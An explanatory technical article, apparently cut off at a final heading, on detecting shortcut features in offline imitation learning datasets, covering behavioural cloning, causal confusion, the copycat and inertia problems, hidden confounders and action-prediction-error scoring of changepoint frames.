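# Detecting shortcut features in offline imitation learning datasets

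## What is a shortcut feature in demonstration data?

Imitation learning methods teach robots, driving systems and simulated characters by example. An expert performs a task while a computer records the sensor readings and the expert's actions. A learning algorithm then fits a policy, a function from observations to actions, to that record. In offline imitation learning, the algorithm has only the record and cannot try out its own actions or query the expert.

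A shortcut feature is a recorded input that predicts the expert's action in the demonstrations but does not cause it, so a policy that relies on it fails when it acts on its own. Demonstration data usually contains some of these inputs, and it records what the expert did but not why.

### Behavioural cloning

A demonstration is one recorded run through the task, a sequence of observations and actions in the order they occurred. The expert is often a person driving the robot by remote control, though Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, points out that a scripted controller or an already trained policy can do the job as well. The simplest way to learn from such runs is behavioural cloning, the supervised training of a policy to output the expert's recorded action for each recorded observation. It cuts the demonstrations into M separate pairs of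 observation o and action a, and looks for the policy π that minimises the average loss

(1/M) · Σ ℓ(a, π(o)).

For continuous actions such as a steering angle, ℓ is usually the squared distance between the expert's action and the policy's. For a choice among a few fixed actions, it is −ln π(a | o), which shrinks as the policy gives more probability to the expert's action. Neither loss depends on whether the policy reaches the destination or uses the right part of the image. Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026) observe in *PerturBot* that the objective rewards agreement with the demonstrated action, regardless of what evidence the policy used.

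The formula also relies on o containing enough information to choose a, which it often doesn't. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (Wen, Lin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a single image from a forward-facing camera, which doesn't show how fast the car ahead is moving or whether anything is alongside. Engineers call this partial observability, meaning that the observation reveals only part of the state of the world. The usual remedy is to give the policy the last few observations and the current one, so that it can work out speeds from the differences between frames. A policy with this longer input is called a history policy, and one that receives only the current observation is called a single-frame policy.

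Driving researchers have reported since 2006 that the history policy sometimes does worse, even though it could ignore the extra frames. Part of the explanation is that two consecutive frames show how the scene is changing, and a network can infer from that what the expert just did. The experiments on causal confusion in the next section address this problem.

A cloned policy can be scored by its open-loop error or its closed-loop performance. Open-loop error is the policy's prediction error on recorded expert data, where a wrong prediction has no effect on the next observation. Closed-loop performance is the policy's success when its own actions determine what it observes next. A slight drift to the left, for example, changes the next image and those after it. The policy's observations then diverge from those in the demonstrations, which is known as covariate shift.

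*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) restates a 2011 bound on how much a cloned policy's errors can compound. If the policy picks the wrong action on a fraction ε of steps, its extra cost over a run of T steps can grow as T²ε rather than Tε. With a 1% error rate and a run of 100 steps, linear growth would allow one additional mistake, while the quadratic bound allows a hundred, or one at every step. Cloned policies often do far better than this worst case, but the bound explains why a small open-loop error guarantees little about how the policy will perform over a full run.

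### Causes and correlates

The term "shortcut feature" comes from work on image recognition. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) applied it to a feature that helps a model on test data from the same distribution as the training data but fails on data from a different distribution. In their toy example, they trained a network to tell stars from moons using images where the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons were in the other two corners. The network learned to classify the shapes by position, so it did well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the positions changed.

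For robot policies, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, give a definition that can serve here. Suppose a set of underlying factors generates each observation. Call u the factors that cause the expert's action and v all the rest. In a picking task, to borrow the example in *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization* (2025), u might be the shape and pose of the object and v a background texture that always accompanies it. Three statements then pin the matter down:

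- The expert responds only to the causes: p(a | u, v) = p(a | u).
- A shortcut is available when u and v are dependent in the training data: p_train(u, v) ≠ p_train(u) · p_train(v).
- A policy takes the shortcut when its output depends on v as well as u: π(a | o) ≠ π(a | u).

Because feature u drives the action and feature v varies with u, v also correlates with the action. A learner that is given only pairs of observations and actions has no direct way to tell which feature mattered. Whether a shortcut is available therefore depends on the dataset. If each object had appeared equally often against every background, the background texture would not have predicted the action.

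Existing definitions differ, and *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified formal one. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (Tanaka, Tanaka and Hatanaka, 2026), which is about choosing optimisation algorithms, requires the spurious feature to add information about the target, beyond what the core feature provides, during training but not in deployment. Under the first of the three statements above, v adds no information once u is known. Both definitions can still apply to the same feature when the policy's input contains only some of the causes, because v can then carry information about the missing ones. For instance, the expert's last action partly reflects a pedestrian who is no longer visible in the current frame.

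Let d be a decision, e the evidence that ought to settle it, and s the shortcut. According to Liu and colleagues, a shortcut exists when I(d; e | s) is close to zero in the successful demonstrations, meaning that e adds almost no information about d once s is known. This can happen because s duplicates e, as when each object name in the instructions always comes with the same verb. It can also happen because the decision never varies, as when every closing of the gripper leads to a lift. In both cases, more demonstrations of the same kind do not reduce the ambiguity.

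### The brake light and the traffic light

Two driving examples recur in the literature. The first is a thought experiment in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019). A car has a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. One network learns to drive from images that include the dashboard, and another learns from the same images with the dashboard masked. Both reach a low training loss, but only the second drives well. Because braking lasts for many frames, the light is a strong predictor in the recorded data that the driver is braking now. When the first network drives, it relies on the light to decide when to brake, but the light doesn't come on until it brakes, so it fails to start braking. In this example, u is the pedestrian in the road and v is the light, which is an effect of braking.

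Switching the light on and off by hand would expose the mistake, because the driver's braking would not change. In the notation of causal inference, a robust policy needs p(a | do(o)), the expert's response when someone sets the observation from outside, but the recording provides only p(a | o). No method for finding shortcuts in a fixed dataset can run this experiment, and de Haan and colleagues note that observation alone cannot in general determine what causes what.

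In the second example, from a 2020 paper by Wen and colleagues, the shortcut feature is the expert's previous action rather than a dashboard light. A car waits at a red light and pulls away when the light turns green. With 0 for brake and 1 for throttle, the expert's actions are 0, 0, 0, …, 0, 1, 1, …, 1. A policy that repeats the expert's previous action is wrong on only one frame, so in a 200-frame recording its mean squared error is 1/200, or 0.005. A policy that uses the traffic light but is off by 0.1 on each frame has an error of 0.01, twice as large, so behavioural cloning favours the copying policy.

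In closed loop, the policy has no expert action to copy, so it repeats its own last action, braking, and the car never moves. This is the copycat problem, in which a cloned policy repeats or extrapolates past actions instead of responding to what it observes. It is a form of causal confusion, a broader failure in which a policy relies on correlates of the expert's actions rather than their causes.

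Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, generalise this arithmetic. They argue that cloning favours the copier whenever the share of frames on which copying fails is smaller than the training error of the policy that would drive best. They offer this as an intuition, not a proof, because a third policy might drive well and fit the data better than the copier. The 2020 paper had proposed that the problem arises when the expert's actions correlate strongly over time and the policy can easily recover past actions from its input. The last two frames can be enough to recover them, even when past actions are not an explicit input. A model trained on past actions alone would go wrong on the same single frame where copying fails, which makes it useful for detection.

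### Predictive, used and harmful

Three claims about a feature are often conflated but need separate evidence: that it predicts the action, that the trained policy uses it, and that using it causes failure. Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, drew this distinction for image classifiers using the example of hummingbird feeders. A feeder is clearly visible in about 15% of the hummingbird pictures in the training set they studied, so it correlates with the class. They call it a spurious feature only if a classifier uses it, and harmful if a picture of a feeder with no bird is enough for the classifier to predict "hummingbird", as happened with four classifiers they tested. They also accept that people use context to become more confident in a judgement, and they do not count every spurious feature as harmful.

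How much a network relies on a feature depends on how easily the network can extract it, as well as how well it predicts the label. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) built artificial datasets with two features. One indicated the right label 90% of the time, and the other did so 85% of the time but appeared in the input at 64 times the strength. Their networks relied on the less predictive feature more than a statistically optimal classifier would. This bias was stronger in deeper networks, while purely linear models were relatively free of it.

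Current robot policies also differ in whether they exploit a shortcut in the same data. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several vision-language-action models, which are robot policies built on a pretrained vision-language model that take images and an instruction and output actions. They trained all the models on the same two simulated tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint, so that the viewpoint identified the task. The small model SmolVLA followed the instruction and showed no shortcut behaviour. A model with the same design but a different vision-language model, PaliGemma, was the most susceptible of the variants they built. Analysing the dataset could have shown that the viewpoint predicted the task, but not which of these models would exploit it.

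A policy can use a shortcut feature without harm until the correlation behind it breaks. For example, a policy that relies on the colour of the table works well as long as the table stays the same. De Haan and colleagues point out more generally that correlates do no damage while training and test data come from the same distribution, since the correlation holds in both. For a background or a camera angle, someone has to change the scene to break the correlation. Past actions are worse because once the policy takes over, the previous action is its own rather than the expert's, so deployment itself breaks the correlation.

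Spencer and colleagues object to calling any of this a causal error. They argue that every relevant variable was observed in the 2019 paper's experiments, so there was no hidden common cause, and that behavioural cloning would recover the expert given unlimited data covering all situations. They blame limited data or a policy class too narrow to contain the expert, with feedback turning small errors into large ones. The disagreement matters less when inspecting a dataset, because both explanations predict low open-loop error alongside poor closed-loop performance. Spencer and colleagues also note that controllers often need to depend on past actions, for example to keep motion smooth, so the last action predicting the next one is not by itself evidence of a fault.

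Speed can be both a cause of the driver's action and a shortcut. The driving policy in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving* (Codevilla et al., 2019) takes the car's speed as input because it could not otherwise learn when to accelerate or brake to reach a desired speed. Human drivers use speed the same way. But a stationary car in the recordings nearly always stays stationary, so low speed also predicts no acceleration. As a result, the trained policies stopped too often and had difficulty starting again, which the paper calls the inertia problem. Inputs therefore have to be assigned to u or v separately for each decision. Speed belongs to u when the decision is how hard to brake, but when the decision is whether to pull away, the traffic light belongs to u and speed is a proxy for it.

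### The main kinds of shortcut

Four kinds account for most of the cases in the literature on robots and driving.

- **Past actions** predict the next action because behaviour is smooth over time, and a policy can exploit them whether it receives them directly or reconstructs them from earlier frames.
- **The robot's own state**, or proprioception (readings such as joint angles, gripper pose and gripper opening), can reveal how far along a familiar motion the robot is, so that a gripper which has closed on nothing lifts anyway.
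- **Camera view and background** can give away the task, as when Xing and colleagues fine-tuned the vision-language-action model π0 on two pairings of viewpoint and instruction, swapped them, and watched it carry out the task that belonged to the viewpoint.
- **Instruction wording** becomes a shortcut when an object's name has only ever come with one operation, so that a policy which has always picked up the bowl may grasp it when told to push it, a failure that Liu and colleagues call noun lock-in.

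## Why does a low error on held-out demonstrations not reveal a shortcut?

Engineers usually check a cloned policy by measuring its error on demonstrations held out from training. This catches a policy that has memorised its training examples, but not one that relies on a shortcut. The held-out demonstrations come from the same expert, machine and places as the training set, so they contain the same correlations. A policy that copies the expert's last action at a traffic light therefore scores about as well on held-out demonstrations as on the training ones.

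Training error and held-out error both estimate the average loss over the situations the expert meets. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that closed-loop success depends instead on whether the demonstrations cover the states that come up during execution.

### Adding the previous action

De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding one shortcut feature to tasks that cloning could already learn. They used MountainCar, where an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill; Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot; and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task, they trained an expert by reinforcement learning, recorded it, and cloned it twice with the same architecture and demonstrations. One clone also received the expert's previous action, as an extra number in MountainCar and Hopper and as a small digit printed on the screen in the Atari games. The other clone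 received random noise in place of that number in MountainCar and Hopper, and the unaltered screen in the Atari games.

Two behavioral clones, one trained with the previous action as an input and one without it, both reached a validation error near zero. The clone without the previous action earned a reward that approached the expert's as the number of demonstrations grew, while the other needed many more demonstrations to do equally well, or never did. In Pong, where the previous action was shown as a digit, the clone that saw the digit had the lower validation loss but also the lower reward, so choosing by validation loss would have selected the worse player.

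The comparison isolates the effect of one input, but the researchers added that input themselves. As a more natural case, they cited *Monocular Plan View Networks for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Devin and colleagues, 2019), which trained policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. The expert was the game's own navigation system, which supplied 2.5 million frames. Each policy received the camera image and an overhead drawing of nearby vehicles and pedestrians. In some versions, the drawing also showed where the car had recently been. The drawing either turned with the car or kept north at the top.

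| Overhead drawing | Car's history shown | Held-out perplexity | Distance between interventions | Interventions per 100 m | Collisions per 100 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns with the car | No | 0.989 | 268.95 | 1.30 | 3.38 |
| Turns with the car | Yes | 0.834 | 144.92 | 2.94 | 6.49 |
| North at the top | No | 0.969 | 235.85 | 1.70 | 2.46 |
| North at the top | Yes | 0.853 | 96.70 | 2.56 | 6.60 |

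An intervention is when the game's driver took over because the car had been stuck or motionless for 30 seconds. The column headed "perplexity" holds the cross-entropy, the average negative log-probability of the expert's action, since perplexity cannot fall below 1. Lower is better in either case.

Adding history improved the held-out score but made the driving worse on all three measures, with both kinds of drawing. The spreads are wide (6.49 collisions, plus or minus 5.72), so no single result is strong evidence, but the direction is the same in every comparison. Wang and colleagues attributed the worse driving to overfitting to the expert's data distribution. Unlike overfitting to a particular sample, this cannot be detected with held-out data from the same distribution.

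### Cars that never restart

The inertia problem, in which a policy uses low speed as a cue not to accelerate, can get worse as the dataset grows. Codevilla and colleagues measured it in the driving simulator CARLA. An episode counted as a success if the car reached its goal in time without a collision. They attributed a failure to inertia if the car had stood still, with no throttle, for at least eight seconds before time ran out. They trained policies on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, all from one town, and the percentage of episodes that failed because of inertia increased with the amount of data.

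Their breakdown of failures compares policies trained on 10 and 100 hours of demonstrations. On empty streets in a new town and new weather, success fell from 90.67% with 10 hours to 55.33% with 100, and timeouts rose from 4% to 42%. In the training town and weather, the two policies succeeded at nearly the same rate, 97.33% and 96.33%. The error on two hours of validation driving did not reveal the difference, even though the researchers used it to decide when to stop training.

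More data helped in the new town under familiar weather, where the 100-hour policy succeeded more often than the 10-hour policy (72.33% against 66%) and timed out less. Codevilla and colleagues attribute the cases where more data hurt to a lack of diversity, since most extra hours of driving repeat a few common behaviours. As a partial remedy, they also trained the network to predict the car's speed from the image, which encourages it to find visual cues to motion. This raised success on the new town's empty streets in new weather from 66% to 90%, though some cars still failed to restart.

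*Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (2026) found a similar failure on a physical robot. It compared held-out error with the results of 930 trials of a low-cost arm on a pick-and-place task. The trials covered 82 saved versions of four types of policy, trained on 12 to 200 demonstrations. Within each type, lower action error went with more success (rank correlations from −0.23 to −0.88), but the number of training demonstrations predicted success just as well. Among policies that differed only in their random seed, held-out error did not predict success.

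The most common failure was that the arm never left its rest pose. This ended 96% of trials for a Diffusion Policy trained on untrimmed demonstrations, and 47% of trials for SmolVLA. A held-out set of demonstrations cannot contain this failure. The failure resembles the inertia problem, but these figures do not establish that a shortcut caused it.

### Two experts with identical recordings

A more sophisticated statistic cannot reveal the shortcut in general either, as a variant of the brake-light example shows. Suppose the dashboard light shows whether anyone was pressing the brake one frame earlier. A driving instructor with a second brake pedal begins every stop when a pedestrian steps out, and the recording starts on the next frame. Each recording then shows, throughout, either a pedestrian and a lit light or a clear road and an unlit light.

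Two experts make recordings in this car. The pedestrian expert brakes exactly when someone is in the road, and the light expert brakes exactly when the light is on.

| Situation | Pedestrian | Light | Pedestrian expert | Light expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded, clear road | No | Off | Drives | Drives |
| Recorded, pedestrian in road | Yes | On | Brakes | Brakes |
| Light switched on by hand | No | On | Drives | Brakes |
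| Light switched off by hand | Yes | Off | Brakes | Drives |

The two experts' recordings match frame by frame, so any number computed from them is the same for both. A detector that has only the recordings must therefore classify the light the same way for both experts, and it will be wrong about one of them. The light is a shortcut feature for the pedestrian expert, but it causes the light expert to brake, so a faithful copy of the light expert has to use it. Only an intervention reveals the difference, since p(brake | do(light on), no pedestrian) is 0 for the pedestrian expert and 1 for the light expert.

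A recording that began one frame earlier, when the expert first pressed the brake, would distinguish the two. It would include a frame with a pedestrian but no light, where only the expert that responds to the pedestrian brakes. Real driving data contains such frames, but they are rare and have little effect on an error averaged over all frames. This is one reason to split validation error by frame type.

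Causal discovery methods, which infer causes from passive records, have a related difficulty. De Haan and colleagues considered the PC algorithm, a standard method that tests whether a variable still carries information about the action once possible common influences are known. In MountainCar, those influences are the previous state and action. Before they accounted for these influences, the two true causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about the expert's action, and the planted shortcut carried 0.654. Afterwards, the values were 0.013, 0.019 and 0.027, so the algorithm would classify none of the three as a cause.

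In MountainCar, the previous state and action completely determine the next state, so the current state adds no information. This deterministic transition violates the PC algorithm's assumption of "faithfulness", which means that two variables are independent only where the causal graph implies it. Anything in view that never changes, such as the windscreen frame or a fixed goal, also violates this assumption.

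Some later work is more optimistic about passive data. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) argues that observational data can reveal causal relations within a single time step if the observations and the action follow a structural causal model, in which each variable is a function of its causes and outside noise. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that recordings can be enough to determine the effect of certain policies, given the structural assumptions in a causal diagram. Neither result contradicts the two-expert example, because the assumptions supply information that the recordings lack. In the car example, whoever draws the diagram has to decide whether an arrow runs from the light to the driver's foot.

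### What a detector needs besides the recordings

The missing information can come from prior knowledge of which feature is suspect, from data sources across which the correlation varies, or from an intervention.

Prior knowledge is the easiest way to identify a shortcut. For example, we may already know that a car's brake light comes on because the driver presses the pedal, or that a cloned policy will receive its own past actions at deployment instead of the expert's. But withholding a known shortcut may not be enough, because another feature may carry the same information. In *Aero-VPA* (2026), a paper on agile flight, the policy copied the last velocity command, and withholding that command made it rely on the measured velocity instead.

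More varied recordings help expose a shortcut only if the suspect correlation varies among them. If one of several recorded cars had a dead bulb, the link between the light and braking would be different in that car, while the link between pedestrians and braking would stay the same in all of them. Recordings from ten more towns would not help if all the bulbs worked. Similarly, *Causal Imitation Learning Under Measurement Error and Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that an extra input can improve a policy's predictions in the training domain but make the policy brittle when the relation between that input and the hidden state changes.

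Intervention is the most direct, and de Haan and colleagues built their remedy on it. They start from an observation made of n separate variables. Each variable either causes the expert's action or does not, so there are 2ⁿ possible causal graphs, over a billion for the 30 variables they used in Pong. One network covers all of them. At each training step the method draws a random list G of n zeros and ones, blanks out the variables marked 0, and gives the network what remains, along with G itself:

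π_G(X) = f([X ⊙ G, G]),

where ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. After training, each choice of G yields a policy that uses only the variables marked 1.

To find the right G, the method then runs the policy for one G through an episode, records the total reward, and fits a linear regression from the entries of G to the rewards collected so far. It draws the next G at random, favoring variables that seem to raise the reward. The regression needs only one weight per variable, plus a constant, so the method doesn't have to score every graph separately. Another version asks the expert what to do in the states where the candidate policies differ most, and favors the G that best matches the answers.

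In MountainCar and Hopper, the search by reward identified the true causes within tens of episodes. Generative adversarial imitation learning, which learns by comparing its behaviour with the expert's, needed about 1,500 episodes to match the search on Hopper. In Pong, the search kept the ball and the paddles and discarded the printed digit. Asking the expert worked in MountainCar and Hopper but not in the Atari games.

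The search also depends on having separate variables to switch on and off. When the researchers mixed MountainCar's three inputs with a random rotation, the reward fell from −137 to −145 for the search by reward, and from −140 to −165 for the search by expert queries. For the games, they first had to train another network to break the image into separate variables, which lowered the reward somewhat. The full method is not offline, because although the first stage uses only recordings, choosing G requires either rewards from acting or an expert who can answer queries.

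### Wrong causes or shifted inputs?

Spencer and colleagues attribute imitation failures to covariate shift made worse by feedback, rather than to mistaken causes, as de Haan and colleagues do. To support their view, they reran plain cloning on common benchmarks, with 25 expert runs per task and seven random seeds. Cloning scored −107.8 in MountainCar against the expert's −99.6, 3,258 in Hopper against 3,554, and 5,349 on Walker2d, a two-legged robot, against 5,496.

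Spencer and colleagues also added the previous action to the input. The score on MountainCar was no worse, at −105.4. Scores fell from 5,349 to 4,451 on Walker2d and from 3,353 to 2,919 on Ant, a four-legged robot, though both results varied greatly between runs. Spencer and colleagues attribute the weak cloning results in earlier papers to weaker optimisation and unsuitable model classes. Their experiments with the previous action leave out Hopper and the Atari games, so they challenge only part of the 2019 evidence. They say that these benchmarks are too easy to show the compounding errors seen in real robots and cars.

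Their theory distinguishes cases by whether the policy class contains the expert and whether the expert visits every state that the policy will reach. If the class contains the expert, enough data solves the problem. If it does not, but the policy visits no state more than C times as often as the expert does, the extra cost of cloning over T steps can grow as TCε, where ε is the error rate on the demonstrations. A simulator can bring this down to Tε: it shows where the policy goes, and training then gives each demonstrated state s the weight

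ρ_policy(s) / ρ_expert(s),

the ratio of how often the policy and the expert visit it. If the class lacks the expert and the expert's visits leave gaps, someone has to ask the expert about the states that the policy reaches.

The two accounts imply different results for the usual remedies. The entry on richer models under mistaken causes is an inference, because de Haan and colleagues kept the architecture fixed.

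| Remedy | If the fault is mistaken causes | If the fault is covariate shift with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| More data of the same kind | The correlation remains, so the shortcut can persist | Helps if the policy class contains the expert and the data covers the relevant states |
| A richer model | May fit the shortcut just as well | Helps if the richer class contains the expert |
| A simulator | Useful for trying out candidate causes and comparing rewards | Useful for finding the states the policy visits and reweighting the demonstrations |

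Results from larger datasets and models do not settle whether the covariate-shift account or the causal account is right. Some of de Haan and colleagues' clones overcame the planted shortcut when trained on many more demonstrations, as the covariate-shift account would predict. The driving policy that was trained on 100 hours of data and kept stopping in a new town fits the causal account better, although Spencer and colleagues could reply that driving in one town does not cover another. Codevilla and colleagues found that a 34-layer network drove better than an 8-layer one, but that a 50-layer network drove markedly worse than the 34-layer one.

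In the recordings of the two experts in the car, the pedestrian and the light always appear together. The recordings therefore fail the coverage condition, and Spencer and colleagues' guarantee for unlimited data does not apply. Under their theory, the remedy would then be to ask the expert, which one version of de Haan and colleagues' search also does.

The accounts differ more sharply on unrecorded variables. *Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (2026) observes that remedies for covariate shift change where the loss is evaluated but not the expert's recorded response to each observation, so reweighting the states cannot correct a response that a hidden variable has distorted. Spencer and colleagues accept that an unobserved common cause would lead to poor performance even with unlimited data.

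### Hidden confounders

A hidden confounder is an unrecorded variable that affects both what the policy observes and what the expert does. *Shaking the foundations*, a 2021 technical report, gives an example with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model trained on the expert's choices and their outcomes, but not on the prize's location, learns that opening a box always yields the prize. When the model chooses, it picks a box at random and then predicts the prize with certainty, although the chance is one half. It treats its own choice as evidence of the prize's location, which only the expert knew. In a longer version with repeated choices among slot machines, the same mistake led the model to repeat its earlier choices and often settle on the wrong machine.

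*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of hidden variable. The first is known to the expert but missing from the recordings, as in the box game. The second is hidden from the expert too, such as gusts of wind that disturb both a drone's position and its controls. If the wind lasts for several steps, earlier states and actions reveal part of it, so a policy cloned from this history learns the expert's intended action plus a prediction of the disturbance. Past actions then improve the policy's fit to the recordings for a reason unrelated to what the expert meant to do.

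Without further assumptions, they note, recordings generally cannot identify the expert's policy. They make two: the disturbance adds to the intended action, and disturbances k steps apart are independent. History older than k steps then says something about the current situation but nothing about the current disturbance. Statisticians call such a quantity an instrument. The method looks for a policy π whose errors average zero given that older history:

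E[aₜ − π(hₜ) | hₜ₋ₖ] = 0,

where aₜ is the recorded action and hₜ the history up to step t.

Shao and colleagues tested this on three simulated robots with a hidden, changing target speed and added disturbances. Plain cloning failed to learn a meaningful policy, with or without history. Their method did best, but its advantage shrank as they raised k from 1 to 20, because older history is less informative about the present. The method also needs a value or upper bound for k, which they say generally cannot be verified from data.

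Zeng, Nie and colleagues (*Confounded Causal Imitation Learning with Instrumental Variables*, 2025) try to find a suitable past state from the recordings. For each candidate, their method fits a function of the current state so that the leftover part of the action averages zero given the candidate. It then tests whether this leftover is fully independent of the candidate. If it is not, the hidden variable still links the two, and the method rejects the candidate.

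The test works under certain conditions on the noise, and Zeng and colleagues prove that it fails without them. If the system is linear and all the noise is Gaussian, every candidate passes, valid or not, even with unlimited data. The fitting step removes any correlation between the residual and the candidate, and jointly Gaussian variables with no correlation are independent, so there is no dependence for the test to detect.

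## How does a model that sees only past actions find the frames that history predicts?

Engineers can suspect that past actions are a shortcut before looking at any data. To find the frames where those actions alone are enough to predict the expert, they can train a network on the expert's past actions, without images or other sensor readings, and measure its prediction error on each frame. A policy could have matched the expert without looking at the scene on frames where the error is low, but it needed other information where the error is high.

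### Computing the score

In their 2021 paper, Wen and colleagues turned this idea into a procedure. They first train an action-only model, a two-layer neural network ψ that predicts the expert's action aₜ from the actions before it. Training minimises the average squared error over the N frames of the dataset:

ψ* = arg min (1/N) · Σ (ψ(aₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₂, …) − aₜ)².

The trained network ψ* then gives each frame its action prediction error, or APE:

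APEₜ = (ψ*(aₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₂, …) − aₜ)².

If an action consists of several numbers, such as steering, throttle and brake, APE is the sum of their squared errors. The frames with the highest APE are the changepoint frames, where the expert's action departs from what past actions predict.

On a small dataset, the network can memorise the recordings, including the moments when the expert changed course, so APE drops where it should be high. Wen and colleagues address this with cross-validation, splitting the data into parts and scoring each part with a network trained on the others. It is safest to keep each demonstration whole, because neighbouring frames are so alike that splitting frames at random would put near-copies of the same moment on both sides.

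Scoring the frames takes little compute because it doesn't use the images. It took under 15 minutes on the largest dataset in the paper, and the scores from one run can be reused for any number of policies trained later.

The cut-off between changepoint frames and the rest is less principled. For driving, Wen and colleagues tried the top 10% and top 20% of frames and chose 10% because the resulting policies received more reward. Choosing the cut-off this way required running policies in the simulator.

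### Two hundred frames at a traffic light

Suppose the 200-frame recording at the traffic light has 100 brake frames (0) followed by 100 throttle frames (1). The action-only model predicts each frame's action from the previous frame's action, so it makes 199 predictions, starting with the second frame.

Of these predictions, 100 follow a brake frame. The next action is brake in 99 of them and throttle in one, so the output with the lowest squared error is the average, 0.01. The other 99 follow a throttle frame, and the next action is always throttle, so the best output is 1.

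| Frames | Previous action | Expert's action | Prediction | APE per frame | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–100 | 0 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 |
| 101 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.9801 | 0.9801 |
| 102–200 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The total is 0.99, and the mean over 199 predictions is about 0.005. The trained model does hardly better than plain copying, which gives a mean of 1/199. Frame 101, where the light turns green, contributes 99% of the total.

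A fixed-percentage cut-off works badly here. The top 10% would be the switch and 19 of the 99 waiting frames, even though all 99 score 0.0001. Plotting the scores before choosing a cut-off would reveal the problem.

The example also shows why cross-validation is needed. A model that received the last 100 actions could recognise a run of 100 brakes and predict the switch perfectly. If the light stays red for a different time in each recording, that rule fails on held-out drives and the switch keeps its high APE. If every red light lasts exactly 100 frames, the rule works on held-out drives too, and the low APE is correct because a policy could learn to pull away by counting frames.

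### Do the high scores fall on the right frames?

Wen and colleagues plotted APE and the errors of a history policy along a validation drive in CARLA, and labelled when the car started, turned right, went straight, slowed for a red light, stopped and set off again. The two curves lined up closely, and the history policy made its large errors at moments such as the start of a turn or the approach to a red light.

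One drive is weak evidence, and those moments might be hard for any policy. The errors over the whole validation set are more informative. Wen and colleagues separated the errors on changepoint frames from those on all other frames for a single-frame policy and a history policy, each with and without the car's speed as an input.

| Validation error (×0.01) | Single-frame, with speed | History, with speed | Single-frame, no speed | History, no speed |
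|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changepoint frames | 4.222 | 4.808 | 11.059 | 7.588 |
| Other frames | 1.157 | 1.016 | 4.316 | 1.441 |
| All frames | 1.464 | 1.395 | 4.989 | 2.055 |

Changepoint frames are harder for both policies. With speed as an input, even the single-frame policy, which has no earlier frames to copy from, has 3.6 times as much error on them as on other frames. But difficulty alone does not explain why the history policy, also given speed, does better than the single-frame policy on ordinary frames and worse on changepoint frames. One would expect that pattern if the history policy relied on past actions. Its average error over all frames is still lower, so selecting by the usual validation error would have picked the history policy.

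Without speed as an input, the history policy is better everywhere because it can infer the car's speed from earlier frames. History cuts the error by 67% on ordinary frames but by only 31% on changepoint frames.

These comparisons are partly circular because the action-only model selected the changepoint frames, so a policy that copies past actions will fail on them almost by definition. The figures support the claim that the history policy behaves like such a policy, but they are not independent evidence that a drive's success depends on these frames.

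Newer robot demonstrations are just as repetitive as the 2019 driving data. In *Rethinking Actions*, Yang, Ai and colleagues (2026) measured how much an expert's action changes from one step to the next in five simulated manipulation environments, with roughly 1,000 to 1,800 held-out demonstrations in each. They rescaled every part of the action to the same spread, excluded the gripper's opening and closing, and repeated the measurement after shuffling the actions within each demonstration. In four environments, consecutive actions differed 24% to 30% as much in the recorded order as in the shuffled order. In the fifth, RoboTwin, the figure was about 4%.

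This comparison needs no training, so it is a convenient first check on a new dataset. However, it detects only similarity between neighbouring actions. A walking robot's joints swing back and forth, so its actions can change a lot at every step and still be easy to predict from the last few.

### Other ways of choosing frames

As an alternative to APE, Wen and colleagues tried a Bayesian changepoint method, one of a general class of statistical methods that look for times when the behaviour of a series shifts. At the traffic light, such a method would find the same switch. The results differ when the shift is predictable. Suppose a robot always closes its gripper after the same slowing-down motion. A changepoint method can mark the closing as a change, but an action-only model learns the pattern from the other demonstrations and predicts it. A copying policy could predict it too, so this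 frame does not discourage copying.

Another alternative is to emphasise rare actions. Wen and colleagues assumed six typical driving situations (going straight, turning left, turning right, accelerating, slowing down and parking) and used k-means, a standard clustering method, to sort the recorded actions into six groups. They weighted each frame by the total number of frames divided by the size of its group. At the traffic light, braking and throttle each fill 100 frames, so every frame gets the weight 200/100 = 2 and the switch between them gets no extra weight. In a long right turn, every frame gets a high weight because right turns are rare, even though the driver is only holding the wheel after the first moments.

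They also tried boosting, which repeatedly trains a history policy and emphasises the frames it gets wrong. All three methods, when used to choose which frames to emphasise in training, produced worse drivers than ordinary history cloning, whereas APE produced better ones.

The more recent *BPP* (2026) selects frames by their content. It uses a vision-language model to pick out meaningful moments in the observation history, and the policy receives those frames instead of the full history. This can catch an event that the expert reacted to only later, such as a person placing an object in a drawer that the robot opens a minute afterwards. APE can't detect that event because the actions don't change when it happens. However, BPP requires someone to decide what counts as meaningful for the task, while APE needs only the actions.

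### Choices that change the score

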